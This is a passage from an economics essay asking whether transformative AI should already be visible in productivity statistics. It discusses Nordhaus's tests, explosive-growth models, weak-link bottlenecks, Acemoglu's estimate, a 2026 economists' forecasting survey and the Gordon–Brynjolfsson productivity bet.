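Premise 1 is weaker if AI has to reach a certain level of ability before it can replace many workers. Nordhaus's simulation keeps the elasticity of substitution constant, but it actually depends on what machines can do. In his own example, cutting an airplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but once the plane needs no pilot, as with a drone, the number of pilots no longer limits output. As with driverless trucks, most of the gain comes only when the machine can do the whole job.

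Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had built this idea into a model years before. In his *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the largest advantage, which makes workers in other jobs more valuable and raises wages. Later, computers take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, report that output in Hanson's model grows by 4.3 percent a year before machine intelligence is widespread and by about 40 percent afterwards.

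If the real economy has such a threshold, data from before the economy reaches it can't show how close it is. Nordhaus's elasticity estimates describe the machines of 1948–2014, and a machine that could do any office job would have a different elasticity.

Transformative AI could approach without any sign in the productivity statistics only if its effects began at a fairly sharp threshold. If AI learned to replace translators one year, accountants a few years later and then engineers, economists should see productivity rise in one industry after another. Slow adoption could hide some of this rise, because firms might take years to use systems that were already good enough. But slow adoption would also delay the transformation, so it is a weak reason to expect one very soon.

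Investment may give an earlier signal than productivity. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. They calculate that this spending makes sense if managers see a real chance of a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The spending is useful evidence of what managers believe, but managers have overinvested in new technologies before.

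A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much premise 1 matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that if it is not coming, the chance of slow productivity growth today is 90 percent.

| How transformative AI would arrive | Chance of slow growth today if it is coming | Chance that it is coming, after seeing slow growth |
|---|---|---|
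| Gradually, as in Nordhaus's model | 30 percent | 8 percent |
| Suddenly, after a threshold | 80 percent | 18 percent |

The first result is (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 8 percent. Slow growth lowers the estimate in both cases, but only slightly if a threshold is likely. Other evidence could reverse the change. In the gradual case, a discovery about AI would return the estimate to 20 percent if it was three times as likely when transformative AI was near as when it was not.

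### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded to the 2015 version of Nordhaus's paper in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that the data contradict the model in four of the six tests, and that the best estimates at the time put the elasticity of substitution below one. He saw this as evidence against Nordhaus's model, which he called "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity".

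Hanson is right, and his point affects Nordhaus's dates as well as his conclusion. Nordhaus used his model to estimate from slow trends that a singularity was about a century away. If the model is wrong, neither that estimate nor the model's 80 percent threshold for capital's share has any special meaning. But Hanson also praised Nordhaus for setting a good standard, and challenged readers to find a simple model of a singularity that fits the data better. Until someone does, supporters of a sudden takeoff can explain why the signs are missing but have few predictions of their own to test.

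Hanson's own case relies on a much longer history. By his estimates, as Gulf News reports them, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Second World War. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted that machine intelligence would cause another jump of this kind. Econlib (2008) quotes his forecast that growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, with the economy doubling in "somewhere from a week to a month". (Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives about three weeks to three months.)

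Growth has jumped above its usual range twice before, so it could do so again. A farmer in 1600 who expected growth to stay within its recent range would have been badly wrong. But two jumps are very few to base a forecast on, and they don't help predict when another might happen.

### The feedback loop behind explosive growth

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether economics ruled out transformative AI this century. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year.

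Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Davidson explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they became richer. This broke the loop, and growth in income per person in the leading economies settled at about 2 percent a year.

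AI that could do people's work would restore the loop. Companies could use extra output to build more AI systems, some of which would make discoveries that raised output again. In this account, the slow growth of recent decades is expected because the number of people no longer rises with output. Davidson expects growth to slow further if such AI does not arrive. The loop explains how transformative AI could follow a long period of slow growth, but it isn't evidence that such AI is near.

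Erdil and Besiroglu, researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI, put numbers on the loop. They write output as

output = A × K^b

where A is the level of technology and K includes both ordinary machines and AI workers. If b is 1, doubling K doubles output. According to the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25 percent, because 2^0.32 is 1.25. Doubling everything therefore multiplies output by 2.5. Firms can then invest more than twice as much as before, so the next doubling takes less time. Growth accelerates whenever b + 0.32 is greater than 1, which means any b above 0.68.

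This is an important reply to the argument that ideas are getting harder to find. The 0.32 figure already accounts for the rising difficulty of research, and it is close to the one third Jones uses. Growth explodes in this model because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that output can pay for more researchers.

Their other main argument needs no new ideas at all. An AI worker that matched an average American worker could pay for itself quickly if it was cheap enough, and its output could pay for more AI workers. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

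cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate the cost at $15,000, based on the price of computer chips and a guess at how much computation the human brain does. The condition then holds if s is at least 20 percent, an ordinary rate for a rich country. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, the AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The result also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. It is best read as showing that explosive growth is possible at plausible prices, which have been falling.

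Erdil and Besiroglu add that rapid automation could cause a temporary burst of growth even if some tasks still required people. In one example, machines do 90 percent of tasks almost for free, and workers and other resources all move to the remaining 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, output rises 100-fold. Average growth would exceed 30 percent a year if the change took less than about 18 years, and would be just under 10 percent if it took 50. They consider this their least reliable argument, partly because nobody knows how many tasks would remain.

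Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson gives lower odds, about 30 percent in one part of his report and more than 10 percent in another.

### Davidson on Nordhaus, and the skeptics' answers

Davidson accepted that Nordhaus's tests were evidence against explosive growth in the near future. They lowered his estimate of its chances before 2040, but hardly changed it for 2050–2100. He wasn't sure how much warning such tests would give, because national statistics combine AI with everything else. In 2021 machine learning was a tiny but quickly growing part of the economy. He cited a market forecast that sales of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would rise by 42 percent a year between 2017 and 2023. He admitted that many small industries grow that fast for a while and never affect the national figures.

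Skeptics can answer that these models predict explosive growth mostly because of their assumptions. If AI can do every job and is cheap to copy, almost any growth model will predict a boom. The difficult question is whether AI can do every job. Nordhaus notes that it would have to "lay hands on patients, read bedtime stories to children, and select presidential candidates" as well as calculate. The models don't predict when machines will be able to do this, so evidence about the real economy still matters.

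The long historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Figures for ancient output are very uncertain, and many economic historians see the industrial revolution as a single step up, in which case there was no steady acceleration for AI to resume. Davidson discusses a model by his colleague David Roodman that fits the record since 10,000 BCE and gives 2043 as its middle estimate for the first year of explosive growth. But models of this kind typically imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7 percent a year, twice its actual rate. When Davidson adjusted for this, the forecast date moved about 40 years later, so slow growth is direct evidence against the forecast, whatever one thinks about thresholds.

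Governments might also hold AI back. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that allowed AI would gain so much. They point to Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament repealed them. The example supports their view that new technology spreads despite restrictions, but Britain was restricting exports. A government would have an easier time keeping AI out of its own hospitals or courts.

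Both sides could at least accept GDP growth as the test. The FAI essay used a simple statistical model of recent American GDP to estimate which growth rates would be surprising. A single quarter of growth at a 5 percent annual rate would be within the normal range, but a 10 percent rate would be far outside it and, unless the economy was recovering from a war, epidemic or financial crisis, would be strong evidence of a new era. Elon Musk had forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, a prediction that is unusually easy to check. Most forecasts of transformative AI allow much more time, so a few years of ordinary growth would not refute them.

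## Why economists expect modest growth even from capable AI

Nordhaus looked for signs of AI in national statistics. Other economists have estimated its effect directly from the tasks it can do and the money it saves. Two of these calculations supported continued skepticism in the 2020s. In the first, output stays limited as long as some essential tasks remain hard to automate. The second calculates the gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Both can produce modest estimates even if AI does extremely well at the tasks it can do.

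### Weak links

Charles Jones uses the 1986 *Challenger* accident to illustrate weak links, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle even though nearly everything else on board was working.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones built a growth model on this idea. Total output in the model comes from many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so the Baumol effect shifts spending toward the work that people still do. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

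Aghion, Jones and Jones compare computers with power plants. Calculation has become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly because the laws of physics limit how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into useful work. AI would still need electricity even if it made every calculation free.

### When half the tasks become free

Suppose an economy has two equal groups of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Total output is then

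output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ a + 0.5 ÷ b)

where a and b are the amounts produced in each group. Both start at 1, so output is 1. AI then raises a, while b stays the same:

| Amount produced by the AI group (a) | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 |

The first doubling raises total output by a third. Going from 100 to infinity adds only 1 percent, because by then the other group accounts for nearly all of the cost.

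Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the limit:

highest possible output ÷ present output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending on the tasks that become free, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If s is one half, output can rise to 1.35 times its present level when σ is 0.3, 2 times when σ is 0.5, and 8 times when σ is 0.75, and it can rise without limit once σ reaches 1.

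The formula assumes that the output of the other tasks doesn't change. But if half of all tasks became free, the people who used to do them could work on the rest. If they were equally good at it, the output of the remaining tasks would double, and so would every limit in the last paragraph. An elasticity of 0.5 would then allow a fourfold increase. Erdil and Besiroglu's example, in which machines took over 90 percent of tasks and output rose 100-fold, assumes that workers switch tasks in this way. If they didn't, output would rise tenfold.

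Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to software, which accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work for free, and that this work makes up a third of the economy. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, GDP would rise by just under a fifth. The same model would give a gain of nearly half if the displaced office workers doubled the output of the remaining human tasks, but this would require workers such as accountants to become competent in jobs such as nursing and electrical work.

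There is strong reason to think the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. If it were one or higher, making a single task free would allow unlimited output, but computers have already made arithmetic almost free without that happening. The exact value is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labor, a related but different measure. The uncertainty matters because free cognitive work would raise GDP by 50 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple it with 0.75.

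### How fast the remaining tasks disappear

Weak links limit the gain from automating any fixed set of tasks, but growth continues if machines keep taking over more tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that this growth can be steady for a very long time. In their model, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Once machines are plentiful, output per person grows at that fraction divided by (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2 percent a year. This may explain why growth stayed fairly steady through two centuries of automation.

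By the same formula, growth of 30 percent a year would require firms to automate about 15 percent of the remaining tasks every year and build the machines just as quickly.

Jones and Tonetti's history of American business supports the emphasis on new tasks. They estimate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no tasks beyond those they already did in 1950. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the estimate falls to 57 percent. Both figures depend on automation rates they got from ChatGPT.

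Some tasks may resist automation for decades. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, the other 95 percent became free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, output would rise about 3.6-fold. After that, it would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5 percent.

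Growth would not stay modest if AI could eventually do everything. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that full automation of production makes growth accelerate without limit. Full automation of research can make income infinite in a finite time, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. The weak-links argument is therefore about how complete automation has to be before growth takes off, and how long that will take. Jones expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

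In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether or not machines can ever do the last 3 percent of tasks. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. Growth is this modest because the simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve at their historical pace.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blogger who had heard Jones speak wrote that automation would come sooner than Jones was willing to imagine, and expected growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth in the fastest case reaches a little under 10 percent in 2040. But that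 case starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the true rate, so its dates are not forecasts for the actual economy.

The blogger's objection is serious. Past automation came from machines built for particular tasks, and each new task needed new engineering. A system that could learn most jobs would remove weak links much faster, though the record since 1950 doesn't show how fast. But the objection needs evidence that such a system is coming soon and that it will handle physical and personal work as well as office work.

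### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), first circulated in 2024. He relied on Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving.

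His main estimate covers ten years and has four inputs:

| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect, as a share of the economy | About 20 percent | 20 percent of tasks |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23 percent | 4.6 percent of tasks |
| Saving in labor costs on each task | 27 percent | |
| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | About 53.5 percent | 14.4 percent saving in total cost |

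Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a 0.66 percent increase in TFP over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points of growth a year.

Acemoglu thought even this was too high. The 27 percent saving came from experiments with writing and customer support, where people can easily judge whether an answer is good. He expected smaller savings on harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his lower estimate for productivity growth, roughly 0.05 percentage points a year, and a GDP gain of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in new equipment.

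This method and the weak-links formula give the same result in simple cases. If software accounts for 2 percent of GDP and becomes free, the saving is 100 percent and the gain is 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti get the same gain with an elasticity of 0.5. Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because the numbers he puts into the calculation are small.

### The disputed inputs

The 20 percent comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had people and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, rate which tasks a language model could speed up. A task counted as directly exposed if the model could cut the time needed by at least half. Later models can do much more, so the 2023 ratings are a poor guide to exposure over the whole decade.

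The 23 percent figure is even less reliable. It comes from a study of when it would be profitable for a firm to build a computer vision system to do a worker's visual inspection. Such systems often need expensive custom development, while language models are cheaper to adapt because one model can do many different jobs with little change.

Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much each matters:

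| Assumption | Addition to TFP growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.07 |
| AI could affect 40 percent of tasks instead of 20 | 0.13 |
| The labor saving is 54 percent instead of 27 | 0.13 |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating | 0.3 |
| All three changes together | 1.2 |

Together, the three changes raise the answer about 17-fold. His arithmetic is sound, but the result is only as good as four uncertain numbers.

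The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same formula with a broader measure of exposure. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, which is true of about 42 percent of jobs. It still projects only a modest gain, with GDP 1.5 percent higher in 2035 and 3.7 percent higher in 2075 than it would otherwise have been.

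Acemoglu's critics also object to what he left out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the most important channels, including research. It argues that AI could double productivity growth merely by leading scientists to rely more on computing.

Leaving research out of an estimate of AI's economic effect matters less over ten years than over fifty. A new drug or material takes years to reach the market, and Bloom and colleagues' results suggest that extra research has a gradual effect. But the critics are right that such an estimate can't set an upper limit on AI's long-run effect.

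Acemoglu's estimate also omits new tasks, which were central to his earlier work with Pascual Restrepo. In that theory, as Aghion, Jones and Jones describe it, growth can stay steady because people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. Acemoglu accepts that AI could create new work but doubts that anyone can yet name it. "I don't think we know those yet," he told MIT. This is a fair reason to leave new tasks out of a ten-year estimate, but it means the estimate covers only the gains from making existing work cheaper. AI could still create jobs that few people can foresee, as the web did after 1995.

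Jones and Tonetti also leave out new tasks, but for a different reason. If every task is essential, inventing another one adds a possible weak link to the economy and may reduce output. They therefore treat inventions as better ways to do old tasks, as when farmers went from tilling soil by hand to using an ox and then a satellite-guided tractor. This works well for farming but is less convincing for products such as video calls, which people value partly because nothing did the same job before.

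### Larger estimates

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked Acemoglu's calculation in 2024 and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, ten times his figure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how fast firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. With Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 percent per task, AI would have to affect almost half of all tasks within ten years, instead of his 4.6 percent, to add 0.7 points a year.

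In 2024, economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They used a model with many industries, in which those that AI helps least hold back overall growth. A later OECD estimate is for labor productivity, which also includes the gain from additional equipment.

| Estimate | Addition to annual growth (percentage points) | Measure |
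|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | TFP |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | About 0.15 until 2035, under 0.04 in the long run | GDP or productivity |
| OECD economists, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5–1.3 | TFP |
| OECD economists, 2025 | 0.4–1.3 | Labor productivity, in countries with high exposure to AI |

The highest and lowest estimates of TFP growth differ by a factor of almost 20, although the economists mostly agree on the method. Acemoglu's estimate is too small to see in the national statistics, while growth at the top of Aghion and Bunel's range would reverse most of the roughly 1.5-point fall in American labor productivity growth after 2004. Growth at that rate would also be about twice the contribution of the late-1990s technology boom, which Karger and colleagues put at 0.65 points of TFP growth a year.

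None of these estimates comes close to explosive growth. This is partly a result of the method, which measures the savings from a one-time change in how people do existing work. Aghion and Bunel expect even the larger gains they estimate to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

### What economists forecast in 2026

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists for detailed forecasts. They also surveyed 52 people who worked in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the American economy as they expected it to be, and then again under three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030:

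| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Average probability among economists |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6 percent |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4 percent |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0 percent |

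In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do but not how widely it was used, so respondents could still expect firms to adopt it slowly.

The median forecasts for annual GDP growth were:

| Group | 2025–29, as expected | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, as expected | 2045–49, rapid progress |
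|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

With growth of 3.5 percent a year, the economy would be 25 percent larger by 2050 than with growth of 2.5 percent. But no group's median forecast came near the 30 percent a year that Davidson calls explosive.

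The economists were slightly less skeptical than their GDP forecasts suggest. Their median forecast under rapid progress was that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050. With fewer people working, GDP can grow modestly while output per hour grows fast. In that scenario, they forecast labor productivity growth of 4.0 percent a year for the late 2040s, well above the rate in either of the two fast periods since 1948. Karger and colleagues stress that the shifts in GDP, participation and wealth all have historical parallels, but a parallel for the productivity forecast would be much harder to find.

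The economists were also very unsure. Under rapid progress, the median economist gave a range of 1.0 to 7.0 percent for growth in the late 2040s, with a 10 percent chance that growth would be lower and a 10 percent chance that it would be higher.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Tom Cunningham, an economist, had argued in 2025 that people disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagreed about how capable it would become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the economists' growth forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into parts:

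| Source of variance | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6 percent | 80.3 percent |
| Disagreement about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 16.1 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI progress | 0.3 percent | 0.3 percent |

For this calculation they combined the slow and moderate scenarios. Most of the variance comes from uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. The disagreement among economists is almost entirely about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

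The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress was. A quarter of them put the chance at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter at 20 percent or more. This disagreement hardly affected their growth forecasts, because they expected rapid progress to add so little. Suppose two economists put the chance at 5 and 25 percent, and both think rapid progress would add 1 percentage point to growth. Their overall forecasts would differ by only 0.2 points. If both thought it would add 20 points, their forecasts would differ by 4 points.

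The method can therefore give the opposite answer, as it does in an invented example from Karger and colleagues. Two forecasters expect growth of 6 to 8 percent under rapid AI progress and about 2 percent otherwise, but they disagree about how likely rapid progress is, so most of their disagreement is about AI. The survey is good evidence that economists disagree mainly about economics, but weaker evidence against Cunningham's view of the wider debate, which includes people in the AI industry who expect far more extreme changes than the survey described.

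### How much the forecasts rely on past growth

When the economists assumed rapid AI progress, their median growth forecast rose by 0.8 percentage points for 2025–29 and 1 point for 2045–49. The increase should have been much larger if doubts about AI were the main reason for their modest forecasts. Most of the gap between those forecasts and explosive growth must therefore come from their beliefs about the economy.

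The economists also gave written reasons for their forecasts. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Others mentioned an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change, or the time it takes to build power plants, chips and data centers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, adds that some doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had.

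The last reason is the weakest because it relies only on past growth rates. Before 1750, no economy had sustained growth of 2 percent a year in income per person, though some later did. The argument from adoption also uses history, but it includes a mechanism, since firms need time to reorganize. This argument supports the forecasts for 2025–29 well.

Slow adoption is a less convincing reason to expect modest growth in the late 2040s. If AI progress were rapid, firms would by then have had at least 15 years to use AI that was as cheap and reliable as a person at most tasks. That is more than twice the seven years it took for firms' gains from earlier information technology to peak, though less than the four decades factories needed for electricity. Economists who still expect growth of only 3.5 percent must have reasons besides delay.

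Weak links could explain the modest forecasts. An economy 25 percent larger in 2050 is not far from Jones and Tonetti's result for free cognitive work, which raises output by just under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3. But the rapid scenario also includes robots that can help in any home or factory, so machines could do much more than a third of the work. To forecast such a small gain, economists would have to expect strong bottlenecks, widespread refusal to use the technology, or large losses from people leaving work. Some did mention mass exits from the workforce and social unrest.

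Past growth rates therefore seem to influence the forecasts strongly, especially the long-range ones, though the slow growth of the 2010s has less influence. The economists' median forecast for 2025–29 is 2.5 percent. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with are lower, ranging from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. The two comparison forecasts available for the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The economists also expected labor productivity to grow by 2.0 percent a year by 2030 and 2.5 percent by 2050, compared with about 1.5 percent in American business in the 2010s. They forecast a return to roughly the postwar average, with a moderate addition from AI.

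Respondents whose 2030 growth forecasts were in the top fifth gave different reasons for them. Some expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh everything holding growth back. Others thought the world might change so much that American GDP would no longer be a useful measure. The more cautious economists agreed that faster research was AI's most promising route to higher growth, so the two sides differ mainly about how soon and how much it would raise growth.

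### Objections to the survey

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have encouraged respondents to forecast growth close to past rates, because it displayed historical data prominently next to the questions. The earlier survey that Davidson described had a similar problem. Hiding the charts from half of the respondents would show how much they affected the forecasts, but Karger and colleagues report no such test.

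The economists who took part may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 90 economists finished the survey, of whom 69 met the criteria for inclusion. The participants were younger and more often European than the economists invited, and had fewer articles in leading journals. The Forecasting Research Institute calls them "leading economists", but only two came from the group selected for being well known. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented regions and levels of experience, which changed the results little. But weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as a stronger interest in AI among those willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

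Each scenario also combines several kinds of progress, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine different machines. The calculation would count some of that difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues answer that respondents' written reasons show a fairly consistent picture. Those who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

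That reply eases the worry about disagreement but raises one about the level of the forecasts. The rapid scenario was supposed to remove the weak link of slow robots, so an economist who assumes slow robots has put it back. Some of the modest growth forecasts may therefore be for a less capable AI than the scenario describes. If so, doubts about AI matter more than the headline comparison suggests.

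The scenarios also describe less capable AI than the most optimistic people in the industry expect. If AI kept improving quickly after 2030, by the late 2040s it would be far more capable than in the rapid scenario, and respondents had to guess how much more. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may leave out the most extreme views.

Expectations about AI were already rising during the survey. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts. This would make sense if beliefs about AI's abilities have only a small effect on growth forecasts. Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* that the survey would remain the best set of estimates available "for some while".

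## The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet and productivity in the 2020s

Gordon and Brynjolfsson have a bet that ends in about three years, well before anyone can check forecasts for the late 2040s. On the website Long Bets, Brynjolfsson predicted that labor productivity in US private nonfarm business would grow more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon bet against him. The loser will donate $400 to charities backed by the evaluator GiveWell, according to the technology blog irvingwb (2021).

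### What each man expected

Gordon argued that growth of 1.8 percent was inconsistent with the historical record. He put the average for the 2010s at 1.1 percent. McAfee notes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post on his newsletter geekway, that growth would have to rise by more than 60 percent to reach 1.8 percent.

Brynjolfsson gave three reasons for expecting faster growth. First, AI was becoming useful in almost every industry and was also speeding up research. Second, firms had already made many of the investments that come before the gains, and the pandemic had pushed them into online shopping, telemedicine and remote work sooner than planned. Third, government spending and low interest rates would lower unemployment and raise wages, giving employers a stronger reason to save labor. He later told Marketplace (2025) that electricity took about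 30 years to deliver its full benefits, and that he expected AI to be much faster because people can use it without special equipment or skills.

Brynjolfsson's claim in the bet is much weaker than some he had made before. In a PBS interview, he predicted "a productivity wave the likes of which we have never seen before", which Gordon called "just a hope". Growth of 1.8 percent, the bet's threshold, would be slightly below the postwar average. The equation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted to past decades predicts growth of about 2 percent after a decade of 1.1 percent growth, so he had reasonable odds even if AI contributed nothing.

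### The average so far

Productivity grew by 2.1 percent a year between the end of 2019 and the first quarter of 2026, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, a commentary on the official data. It then rose at annual rates of 2.1 percent in the second quarter and 3.6 percent in the third. Compounding these rates gives the average so far:

| Period | Growth (percent a year) | Total rise (percent) |
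|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 to end of 2029, needed for Brynjolfsson to win | 1.8 | 19.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026, actual | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 to end of 2029, still needed | 1.1 | 3.5 |

Brynjolfsson is ahead. The rate he still needs happens to equal Gordon's figure for the 2010s. If growth dropped to 1.5 percent, the rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives for the previous business cycle, the average for the decade would still be about 1.9 percent. (Rounding in the published figures could move the rate still needed by about 0.1 points either way.)

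Gordon could still win if there is a bad recession or the Bureau revises its figures down. Three years is a short period, and output per hour in the whole economy grew by only 0.47 percent a year in 2010–15. In August 2026, 14 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning. Their forecast came before the strong third quarter, but it seems sensible given how much productivity growth varies.

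### The latest official figures

The Bureau published the third-quarter figures on November 5, 2026. Economists had expected productivity to grow at an annual rate of 2.8 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Manufacturing contributed little, with productivity up just 0.3 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

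An annual rate shows how much output per hour would grow in a year if one quarter's growth continued. In the quarter itself, output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent. The change over the past year is a steadier guide, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts it at 2.1 percent.

Quarterly figures also change a good deal after publication. In August 2026, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, listed the official index at 119.594 for the first quarter and 120.017 for the second, an annual growth rate of 1.4 percent. Later revisions raised that rate to 2.1 percent. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was revised down from 2.8 to 1.8 percent because the Bureau had overestimated output, according to Haver Analytics' *Productivity Growth* (2026).

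TFP growth has been less impressive. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* gives these annual rates:

| Year | TFP growth (percent) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | −1.1 |
| 2023 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 0.8 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows that TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025. If AI had already started a productivity boom, one would expect growth to have sped up. But it still averaged 1.3 percent a year over 2023–25, well above the 0.4 percent the Bureau reported for 2005–18.

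### How the pandemic distorted the figures

The jump in 2021 and the fall in 2022 probably had little to do with technology. In his August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson attributes most of the swing to changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their workers and equipment.

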